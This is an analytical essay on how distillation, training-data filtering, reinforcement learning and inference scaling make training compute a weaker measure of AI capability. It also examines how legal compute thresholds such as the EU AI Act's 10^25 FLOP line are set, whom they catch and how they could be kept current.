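### Learning from another model

In distillation, one model (the student) learns from the output of another (the teacher). The student can learn from the teacher's written answers or from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. The probabilities contain more information. If the next word in a story is "dog", the teacher might also give "puppy" a high probability and "carburettor" almost none, which ordinary text doesn't show.

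Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied the version with probabilities, using models of up to 12.6 billion parameters. They separate the compute into three parts. With the usual approximations, the total is

C ≈ 6·N_S·D_S + 2·N_T·D_S + 6·N_T·D_T

where N_S and N_T are the parameters of the student and the teacher, D_S is the number of tokens the student trains on, and D_T is the number the teacher trained on. The terms cover training the student, running the teacher on the student's text, and training the teacher.

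Suppose a student model with 8 billion parameters trains on 1 trillion tokens, and its teacher has 400 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training the student takes 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, running the teacher takes 8 × 10^23, and training the teacher took 3.6 × 10^25. Counting only the student's training captures less than one seven-hundredth of the total.

Busbridge and colleagues found that if a developer has to train a teacher for only one student, ordinary training with the same total compute always gave a better model of the same size than distillation. Distillation is more efficient when the teacher already exists or will have other uses, but only up to a certain amount of compute, which is higher for larger students. Past that amount, ordinary training does at least as well. A better teacher can produce a worse student if the student is too weak to imitate it.

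A company that trains its model on the outputs of another company's model benefits from compute that the other company paid for. In 2025, DeepSeek openly used this method with its own reasoning model, R1. It generated about 800,000 training examples with R1, then fine-tuned six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on them. If an example averages 5,000 tokens, one pass takes about 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP for the largest of the six, which has 70 billion parameters. Pre-training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3,700 times as much. The fine-tuning therefore adds almost nothing to the smaller model's measured training compute, even though much of its new reasoning skill comes from R1.

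The European Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data that isn't public. This fixes only part of the problem, because it leaves out the compute that trained the teacher. But counting all of the teacher's training would add the same 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to every student of the 400-billion-parameter model, including tiny ones that learned little from it. A regulator would probably learn more from the teacher's name than from any combined total.

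### The allegation about Kimi K3

Distillation became a diplomatic issue in July 2026, shortly after the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model whose parameters it planned to publish. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Fable, a leading Anthropic model, to develop K3. The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* reports that he also accused the company of switching between several access methods to avoid detection.

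*White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Moonshot hadn't publicly responded by 23 July. The Chinese government had rejected similar accusations before, crediting the country's progress to domestic research, investment and international cooperation. Some experts also doubted that Fable could have been the main source of K3's abilities, because Fable had come out only shortly before K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers pointed to a lack of evidence.

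The Insider's Russian-language article *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* describes an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which found that Moonshot's K3 identified itself as Anthropic's Claude in a significant share of its answers. This is weak evidence of deliberate copying, because a model could pick up the habit from Claude's answers on the public web. In February, Anthropic had accused Moonshot of using fake accounts for more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude.

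Even if that number is right, K3 could still have taken a lot of compute. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, 3.4 million exchanges would come to about 7 billion tokens, less than 0.05% of a 15-trillion-token dataset. That much data could be very useful for teaching a pre-trained model to write code or use tools, but it can't replace pre-training. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had obtained servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, probably to train its models. If he is right about both the distillation and the servers, Moonshot was using distillation alongside large amounts of compute.

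### Equal compute, different knowledge

A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, which takes about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP per model. They trained one model on the unfiltered data. For others, they removed documents about biology that someone might misuse and replaced them so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

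The filter had two stages. A program first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list, and more than 90% of documents passed without being flagged. A small classifier could then check the flagged documents. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pre-training set. Filtering with both stages took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

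The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed material. They did about as well as chance when the researchers scored each answer separately, so that a model couldn't compare the options. They showed no loss on tests of unrelated knowledge and common sense. The filtered models still resisted relearning the material after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood.

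A filtered model could still answer the questions well when given a passage containing the answer, so a search tool would restore much of what the filter removed. No defence in the study withstood further training combined with such passages. The questions also test facts that stand in for dangerous knowledge, so they don't directly measure whether a model could help somebody carry out an attack.

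Filtering may matter more as models grow. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that a filtered model's loss on the filtered subject falls more slowly with compute than an unfiltered model's. If, to use invented numbers, the two losses started equal and fell as C^(−0.04) with the filter and C^(−0.05) without it, a thousandfold increase in compute would improve the filtered model only as much as about a 250-fold increase would improve the unfiltered one. A regulator who knew only the two models' FLOP counts would overestimate what the filtered model knows about that subject, and the error would grow with scale.

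### The lower threshold for biology

The opposite problem arises when developers use almost all of their compute on one sensitive subject. The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, addressed this by setting a separate threshold for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA and protein sequences. That threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the order's general threshold.

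The likely reason is that such models are specialised. A general language model spreads its training over law, cookery, computer code and everything else on the web, while a biological model uses nearly all of its training to learn how sequences relate to what molecules and organisms do, so it can be very good at biology with far less compute. Training AlphaFold 2 took fewer than 10^23 operations, which puts it below even the lower threshold. Practically every biological model of the time would have fallen below a threshold of 10^26.

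The lower threshold loses some advantages of a high one. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed, a run of 10^23 operations costs about $70,000, which many university laboratories can afford. The 758 H100s that the November 2026 rule allows without a licence could finish it in about four days. The lower threshold therefore covers academic researchers whom a high one would exclude, and most of their models are for medicine or basic science.

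The word "primarily" also leaves a gap. If a developer trains a general model with 10^25 operations and uses 1% of them on biological sequences, that is 10^23 operations on biology. But the model wasn't trained primarily on biological data, and it is well below the general threshold, so the order wouldn't have required a report on it. The risk also depends on which sequences are in the data, since a model trained on plant proteins and one trained on human viruses can use the same number of operations.

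### General ability and particular risks

Data scarcity, data quality and distillation all make compute a less reliable measure of general ability. When a developer repeats text too often, the FLOP count overstates the model's ability, and a regulator may order evaluations of a fairly ordinary model. The count understates the ability of models built with good filtering or distillation, so a regulator may miss them, which is worse. Distillation causes the largest errors, because the count can leave out hundreds of times as much compute as it includes. Scarcity matters least for now, but it could become important if leading training runs grow another fiftyfold.

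Removing a dangerous subject from the data, or training on little else, mainly makes compute a worse measure of particular risks. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were about as good as the unfiltered one at everything the researchers tested except the removed biology, so their equal FLOP counts were a fair guide to their general ability but a poor guide to their knowledge of that biology. Distillation can have a similar effect if the student learns a single dangerous skill from a stronger teacher.

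A developer could correct much of the error in compute-based estimates of a model's general ability by reporting how many unique tokens it used, how often it repeated them and which other models' outputs it trained on. To judge particular risks, a regulator would need to know what the data contained. It would still have to test the model, because a search tool can supply what the training data left out.

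## When capability comes from reinforcement learning and inference

Until about 2024, developers put nearly all of a language model's training compute into pre-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the usual ratio of pre-training to post-training at 100 to 1. With reasoning models, developers began using much more reinforcement learning after pre-training, and the finished models use many more operations on each answer. The AI Act counts the reinforcement learning as training compute but not the operations used on answers, because users request those answers after release.

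### Learning from attempts

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually starts with problems whose answers a computer can check. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, had a model write 16 attempts at each mathematics problem, with up to about 14,000 tokens per attempt. A program gave each attempt a reward and compared it with the average for that problem:

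advantage = reward − average reward of the 16 attempts

Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those in attempts with a negative advantage less probable. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and four of sixteen attempts succeed, those four have an advantage of 0.75 and the other twelve have −0.25. If all sixteen fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The method therefore depends on a pre-trained model that can already solve some of the problems. Learning is also slow for the compute used, because thousands of tokens produce a single reward, whereas pre-training corrects the model on every token.

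Developers use very different amounts of compute for this. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that post-training took about 20% of DeepSeek-R1's total compute. For R1-Zero, a version that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone, Khatri and colleagues give a much lower figure of 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75% of pre-training. The figures cover different models and stages of training, but 20% looks high next to DeepSeek's own chip-hours. According to Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), xAI reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training for Grok 4. Counting only pre-training, as Heim and Koessler proposed in 2024, would then miss about half of Grok 4's training compute.

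### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI's earlier GPT models each used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* from the news site Transformer. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 instead used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as coding.

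Epoch AI's explanation is that post-training had become the better investment. It estimates that the new reasoning methods let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold and keep the same performance. In its example, a developer that spends $2 million on post-training gets the same result from $20 million of pre-training with the new methods as from $200 million without them. A tenfold cut would reduce a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP to 9 × 10^24, just under the AI Act's threshold of 10^25. Epoch AI calls the tenfold figure rough because it comes from limited data and depends on the test.

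OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that this would have taken more experiments, training problems and time than the company had while competitors were ahead of it in coding.

The comparison covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute in total to develop GPT-5, because OpenAI's estimated spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A regulator counting only the final run's FLOP would have seen a decline while the company's use of compute was growing.

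Growth in post-training compute barely changes a model's total training FLOP while post-training is small, but has a large effect once it approaches the size of pre-training. If post-training starts at 1% of pre-training compute and grows tenfold three times, the total rises by 9%, then 82%, then 450%. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute grows tenfold every four months, which would take it from 1% of pre-training to parity in eight months. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 but appears not to have disclosed its training compute, so outsiders can't easily check this forecast.

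### Predicting the results of reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues looked for a scaling law for this stage of training. They measured the share of attempts that succeeded on 1,000 problems they had kept out of training, and fitted

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R is the success rate, C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting success rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With invented values of R₀ = 20%, A = 60%, B = 1 and C_mid = 10,000 chip-hours, the success rate is 40% after 10,000 hours, 56% after 100,000 and just under 60% after a million. The last tenfold increase therefore buys very little.

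The largest run took 100,000 chip-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely matched the second half. But the performance ceiling depended on the training method. Under one method, calculating the last layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Some methods that looked better early on had lower ceilings, so a developer who chose a method after a short trial could pick the wrong one.

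These forecasts cover a much shorter range than those for pre-training. Khatri and colleagues mostly predicted results over a doubling of compute, for the same model and similar problems, while the Marin Community forecast the loss of a pre-training run about 300 times larger than the runs it based the forecast on. Reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, so a method tested only over a doubling is of little use for predicting the next model's performance.

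*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the curve with a simpler formula in which success rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute. Both fit the measured range closely, with an average R² above 0.99. Predictions up to twice the compute were reliable for mathematics but varied more for coding and planning. Further out, the two must diverge, because the curve levels off while the simpler formula eventually predicts a success rate above 100%. Forecasters can't determine from the close fit where the levelling off begins.

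### The same training total, a hundred times more compute per answer

The model in the earlier worked example had 289 billion parameters and took 10^25 FLOP to train on 5.8 trillion tokens. At 2 operations per parameter, it uses about 5.8 × 10^11 FLOP to generate a token. Suppose it gives 100 million answers a day:

| Tokens per answer | FLOP per answer | FLOP used in training | Days until inference has used as much as training |
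|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.8 × 10^14 | 10^25 | 173 |
| 10,000 | 5.8 × 10^15 | 10^25 | 17 |
| 100,000 | 5.8 × 10^16 | 10^25 | 1.7 |

The model in the last row uses a hundred times more operations on each answer than the one in the first, and may solve much harder problems, but its training total is the same. (The simple formula somewhat understates the cost of the longest answers.)

A user can also spend the extra compute on many short attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

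1 − (1 − p)^k

If p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, is 1%, ten attempts give a 10% chance of at least one success and a hundred give 63%. The extra attempts help only if somebody can recognise a successful one, because a user who picks one of the hundred at random still has a 1% chance of being right.

Companies don't appear to have published figures for how they divided their compute between training and inference in 2026. For earlier years, *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites reports that inference took 60% of Google's machine-learning energy between 2019 and 2021, and 65% for a Meta language model in 2022. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes from media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, not to inference or final training runs. These figures come from different companies and measure different things, so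 they don't show whether inference's share is rising.

### What more tokens buy

The best public evidence on inference comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models unusually large token budgets, which covered everything a model read and wrote during a task. A program summarised earlier work when the text got too long, and models could submit new answers after a failure.

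On 71 cybersecurity tasks, in which a model has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, though "improving" required a gain of only at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. Still, AISI reports that models solved about 8% of its narrow cyber tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and that the latest models did even better above 100 million. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI wrote with Irregular, which also tests models' hacking skills, recommends using large budgets when testing recent models.

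The results elsewhere were mixed. McFadyen and colleagues compared scores at the budgets that testers usually allow with scores at much larger ones:

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
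| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software tests were small partly because their usual budgets are already large. AISI found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench by about 25%. HealthBench scores, by contrast, barely moved when the budget grew more than 600-fold. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied a lot between models.

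In some runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, this nearly doubled the gain from the larger budget, from 8.3 points to 15.5. The cyber runs always included such feedback, which is fairly realistic because an attacker can see whether a break-in worked. It would be much less realistic for someone planning a laboratory experiment, who may wait weeks for a result. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports AISI's conclusion that extra compute helps most where agents can verify their own work.

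### Forecasting with several curves

Performance still follows compute in these results, so forecasting remains possible. The Decoder reports that across 289 software and cyber tasks, the number of tokens an agent needs follows a power law in the time a human expert would take. A forecaster who knows how long a task takes an expert could use this relationship to estimate how many tokens a model might need to complete it.

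A forecast now needs separate curves for pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference, and these curves affect one another. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, a larger model outperformed an 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. They leave a formula that combines pre-training compute, model size and reinforcement learning data to future work. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually score higher at large inference budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, so a forecaster can't simply reuse an older model's inference curve.

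Developers decide how much compute to use for training, but users decide much of the compute used after release. A company releasing a model can't know how much the most determined user will use on a single task two years later. A useful forecast therefore specifies the amount of inference compute, such as a model's chance of completing a certain kind of attack with 10 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets and comparing models at equal ones. Scores at high budgets show what a rich attacker could do, and those at low budgets show what almost anyone could do.

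This difficulty affects AISI's own forecasts. AISI tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long each task takes a person. It allows 2.5 million tokens per attempt, so a task that needs 10 million counts as a failure. Two recent models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, completed nearly all of the longest tasks within this limit, so AISI needs harder tasks, more than larger token budgets, to find their limits.

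### Ord's two scenarios

Toby Ord, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that the consequences for governance depend on whether companies use the extra inference to answer users or to train better models inside the lab.

If extra inference compute goes to users, a model below a training threshold could perform like one above it. Ord cites research from Epoch AI in which ten times more inference improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training. At those rates, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would need between 10 and about 125 times the usual inference to match one trained with 10^25. In Ord's own example, a 10^24 FLOP model uses 10,000 times more inference to match a 10^27 FLOP model. This is consistent with the same rates, but only if the gains continue that far, and Ord notes that they often level off after a few factors of ten.

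Expensive inference also makes stolen or published parameters less useful to anyone who wants to run a model at scale, because they still have to pay for the chips. Ord says this would only "somewhat" reduce the risks of open models, a qualification missing from the abstract of the February version, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). The qualification matters because an attacker may need very good performance on only a few tasks, such as finding information needed to get a chemical weapon. If extra inference can make up for weaker training, more models become dangerous in this way.

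In the other scenario, a company uses a lot of inference compute to produce good answers, trains a new model to give similar answers without the extra compute, and repeats the process. AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. Ord gives its final Elo rating as 5,185 when it searched through possible moves and 3,055 without search, which is still professional level. Taken at face value, the gap of 2,130 points means that the trained network without search would win about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search. Ord doesn't know whether this process would work for language models, whose answers are often harder to check than the result of a game, and points out that no lab had visibly succeeded with it by October 2025.

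Compute used in this way counts as training compute, but a company might keep the resulting model to itself. Ord says the AI Act requires oversight only when a company places a model on the EU market. In *Beyond Training*, Samar Ansari cites a legal analysis in which Pistillo concludes that the Act also covers internal use, with narrow exceptions. If Ord is right, a company could improve its best model for months before a regulator learned about it. He suggests requiring companies to disclose what their current systems can do.

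Ord would keep training thresholds, because models with a lot of training compute benefit from extra inference too, and the most capable models will probably still need large amounts of compute. He suggests a second threshold, perhaps at 10^24 FLOP, for models whose post-training prepares them to use a lot of inference. This would catch more of the relevant models, but officials would have to decide which kinds of post-training qualify.

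### Putting duties on inference

Ansari examines how the AI Act's threshold, the revoked US order and the UK's non-statutory approach treat inference. None attaches a duty to it. The sample is small, and Ansari's description of all three as "silent" is slightly too strong for the EU. Ord points out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models tells developers to account for inference compute when they assess risks. That affects how developers test a model, but it doesn't require anyone to report or limit how much compute users consume.

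Ansari then rates twenty ways to govern inference and finds that fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial products. The simplest is to meter token use. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon already record the tokens in each request, and they count reasoning tokens because customers pay for them. They also link requests to accounts and can limit each account's usage. A law could require providers to keep these records and report unusually heavy use. Converting tokens into FLOP also requires the number of active parameters, which providers know but often keep secret.

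A provider could also run a model in a sealed part of the chip that proves which software produced an answer, but the big providers don't yet offer this for their models. Mathematical proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer still need research. Ansari assigned the ratings alone, and a second person who checked seven of them agreed on five.

These methods work best when the provider cooperates. Ansari finds none of them adequate against a state that runs the model itself and has strong technical skills. A user can also spread requests over many accounts, and somebody who downloads a model and runs it privately has no provider to keep records. Monitoring individual requests is also more intrusive than monitoring training runs, because requests can contain medical questions and business plans.

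### Do capacity rules still work?

Defenders of compute governance can reply that heavy inference also needs chips. A government that knows who has large clusters, or can deny them to certain buyers, has some control over what those buyers run, even if no law mentions inference. We can test this reply on a single expensive task and on a service with millions of users.

An attacker could give the 289-billion-parameter model 100,000 times the usual compute for one task, a factor that Ord also considers. That is 100 million tokens, as much as AISI allowed for its longest cyber exercise, and about 5.8 × 10^19 FLOP. Eight H100s have just enough memory to hold the model. At 10% utilisation, with several attempts running side by side, the chips would finish in about 20 hours. At the $1.80 per chip-hour that Heim and Koessler assumed, this would cost about $300. Even if that estimate is ten times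 too low, no rule aimed at large clusters would cover the task. A company with 758 H100s, roughly the limit in the November 2026 export rule, could run more than a hundred such tasks a day.

If the attacker uses a company's online service, the provider could see the 100 million tokens. But a software firm with 1,000 programmers who each use 100,000 tokens a day would reach the same total daily, so the total alone would not identify the attacker. If the attacker has the model's parameters, nobody may be monitoring the use.

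Mass deployment is much harder to hide. At 10% utilisation, giving 100 million people a 1,000-token answer every day takes about 6,800 H100s. At 100,000 tokens per answer, it takes 680,000, almost seven times as many as in xAI's Memphis cluster, and the chips alone could draw 480 megawatts. Ord warns that inference, unlike training, can easily be spread across many places, which makes it harder to monitor through large data centres. But a company that wanted to stay below the export limit at every site would need about 900 sites, and it would still have to buy all the chips.

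When a new capability needs a hundred times more inference, a developer with a fixed number of chips can use it on only 1% as many tasks. Capacity rules can therefore slow harms that depend on volume, such as automated fraud against millions of people, but can't prevent a harm that needs only one success. Ord thinks the first systems to match human workers might cost more than the people they could replace. If so, governments could see what such systems can do before many people can afford them.

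## How legal thresholds are set, whom they catch and how they can be kept current

Most laws that single out powerful AI models identify them by training compute, and nearly all of these laws set the threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 operations.

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Main duties above it | Revenue test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10^25 | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | None | In force; the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026 |
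| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | 10^23 | Document the model, respect copyright, summarise the training data | None | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Report training plans, security measures and test results | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Rule (2025) | 10^26 | Get a licence to export a closed model's parameters | None | Never enforced; withdrawn in November 2026 |
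| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) | 10^26 | Publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework | $500 million a year for the extra duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025, since amended) | 10^26 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $500 million a year | Takes effect in January 2027 |
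| South Korea's AI Basic Act and its decree | 10^26, plus other criteria | Identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's lifetime | None for these duties | In force since January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year for fines |

Under the Commission's guidelines, a model generally counts as general-purpose if it passes the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP of training compute and can generate text, speech, images or video. A model that only forecasts the weather doesn't qualify, however large it is. The duties jump at 10^25 FLOP instead of growing gradually, as *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German trade-press article in Digital Magazin, stresses.

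A company that modifies someone else's model can also become responsible for it. The guidelines set the threshold at a third of the original model's training compute, which is high. DeepSeek-R1's post-training used an estimated 20% of its total compute, or a quarter as much as pre-training. A company that did the same work on someone else's base model would stay below the threshold, even though that work turned an ordinary model into a reasoning model.

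The revenue tests in California and New York exempt universities and small firms from the heavier duties, but they can also exempt a company with wealthy investors and no sales. Such a company could afford a training run of 10^26 operations, which costs about $70 million at the prices Heim and Koessler assumed. The version that New York's legislature first passed used a test based on the cost of training, which doesn't have this gap. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million, a rare attempt to address distillation in law.

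### Where the numbers came from

Neither the EU nor the US derived its threshold from a measurement of danger. Erben and colleagues think the EU's negotiators probably chose 10^25 to capture models at least as capable as the best at the time. Outside estimates for GPT-4, the leading model when they agreed on the text in December 2023, range from just below that figure to five times that figure. The EU's rule therefore covered a few existing models from the start, while the US order's higher threshold was meant for the next generation.

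The AI Act's compute threshold is fixed, but the capabilities of the most advanced models keep rising. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. If David Sacks is right that leading models now take about 10^27 FLOP to train, a model just above the threshold used about a hundredth of their compute. The presumption that such a model matches them is hard to justify.

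### What follows from crossing the line

Heim and Koessler propose using a training compute threshold as a filter. Models that cross it would be tested, and the results would determine which safeguards the developer needs. Most AI law would not depend on training compute. A rule against discrimination in hiring software, for example, should apply whatever the size of the model.

The AI Act mostly follows this design. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that, in this exceptional case, the model's specific characteristics mean it doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Exceeding the threshold therefore shifts the burden of proof to the developer but doesn't settle whether the model is dangerous.

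In a hypothetical example, 20 of 300 models are dangerous, and a threshold picks out 50 models, including 18 of the dangerous ones. Only about a third of the models above the threshold are dangerous, but the regulator finds 90% of the dangerous ones by examining a sixth of the total. The developers of 32 harmless models pay for evaluations they didn't need, and the regulator misses two dangerous models unless it has another way to find them.

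Developers planning a training run slightly above a compute threshold can get under it with little loss of performance. According to the refitted Chinchilla formula, cutting a run from 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to just under 10^25 raises the reducible loss by about 3%, which few users would notice. Heim and Koessler argue that compute is hard to game because using less of it makes a worse model, but this argument is much weaker for a developer that would have to cut its compute by a sixth than for one that would have to cut it a hundredfold. A developer competing to build the best model won't train at a hundredth of its rivals' scale to avoid legal obligations, so this kind of avoidance matters mostly for middling models.

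### How many models the thresholds catch

A fixed threshold catches more models every year. Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated how many in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They used Epoch AI's data on notable models from 2017 to 2023 to project how future releases would be distributed by training compute, then counted the models above each threshold.

| Threshold | Forecast |
|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 103 to 306 models in total by the end of 2028 |
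| 10^26 FLOP | 45 to 148 models in total by the end of 2028 |
| A tenth of the largest training run so far | 14 to 16 new models a year |

The last row gives new models per year, so it would add up to about 60 models from 2025 to 2028, which is fairly close to the lower end of the forecast for 10^26. But the number of new models above a fixed threshold grows each year, while the number above a relative threshold stays roughly constant.

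Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP, apparently in June 2025. Reaching the range that Kumar and Manning give for the end of 2028 would require growth of 40% to 90% a year, which is quite plausible. But the count is partly guesswork, because Epoch AI estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores when the developer discloses nothing useful. A regulator can't reasonably impose legal duties on the basis of such an estimate alone.

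Epoch AI projects that about 30 models will exceed the higher threshold, 10^26 FLOP, by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Steady percentage growth between those dates would bring the total to a little over 100 at the end of 2028, within the range of 45 to 148 that Kumar and Manning forecast. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the forecasts were independent, because both use Epoch AI's data and assume that compute will keep growing.

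Erben and colleagues also tried to predict how many models would be above 10^25 on three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Their estimates ran from 25 to 2,007. That range is too wide for an agency to plan its staffing, even though the dates were at most about a year away.

The Commission's caseload could be a good deal smaller than these totals suggest. Some models never reach the European market, and some are too specialised to count as general-purpose. A developer may also release several versions of one model, which a forecaster might count separately but a regulator might assess together.

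The number of models in scope would still be large for the staff available. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If the team stayed that size and every model in the forecast for 2028 were in scope, each person would have about three to nine models. With a relative threshold, the unit would have more than two people for each new model. Evaluating a leading model for skill at hacking or biology takes a team of specialists weeks, so even two people per model is not many.

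### Up or down?

Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. It would need to rise if the regulator wants to see new capabilities as they first appear, and fall if the regulator wants to cover every model that has reached a certain level of capability. Erben and colleagues raise this as an open question about the AI Act.

To stay at a fixed distance from the frontier, the threshold has to rise as fast as the compute of the largest training runs, about 4.5-fold a year. To stay at a fixed level of capability, it has to fall as algorithms improve. Starting from 10^25 FLOP:

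| Years later | Fixed distance from the frontier | Fixed capability, efficiency improving 3-fold a year | Fixed capability, efficiency improving 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 2.0 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 9.1 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

After three years, the thresholds needed for the two goals would differ by a factor of about 2,500 at the slower rate of progress and 20,000 at the faster one. Leaving the threshold at 10^25 serves neither goal. A threshold that tracked a fixed capability would fall to 10^23 in four years or less, and every general-purpose model would then count as a systemic risk under the Act.

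Regulators have good reasons not to lower a compute threshold as fast as the compute needed for a given capability falls. Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms and cheaper chips bring less wealthy developers above any fixed threshold. A training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million at their 2024 prices and may cost $4 million now, so the duties start to apply to developers who can't easily meet them. Lowering the threshold would make this worse, and it would also cover old models that nobody had worried about. Erben and colleagues say that a regulator might have to exempt models by date to avoid covering those.

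Society also adapts. Once defenders have used a new kind of model to repair their systems, the same capability does less damage. Heim and Koessler add that the number and skill of attackers can change, as can public institutions' ability to cope with an emergency. These changes can increase or reduce the risk, so they are a reason to review the threshold, but not necessarily to raise it.

Erben and colleagues want the AI Act's threshold to track the frontier, capturing the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They would raise it to 10^26 FLOP now and review it twice a year. At current growth, each review would have to allow for training compute doubling before the next one. When older capabilities spread to smaller models, they would turn to other rules and lower the threshold only as a last resort.

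Their main argument for 10^26 is that the current line catches previous-generation models that probably don't pose systemic risks. This is persuasive for a model from 2023 but less so for a new one. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 has as much effective compute as one trained with 1.35 × 10^27 in 2023, far more than anyone used then. A threshold of 10^26 would exempt it from the Act's systemic-risk duties unless the Commission designated it individually. The model would be well behind the frontier but would probably outperform every model the negotiators had in mind when they chose 10^25.

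The law could attach different duties to different thresholds. Notifying the Commission takes a developer very little effort, so the threshold for notification could stay at 10^25, while full evaluations could start at 10^26. The 36 people in Brussels would then know about the smaller models without having to examine each one, and could still designate any that looked worrying.

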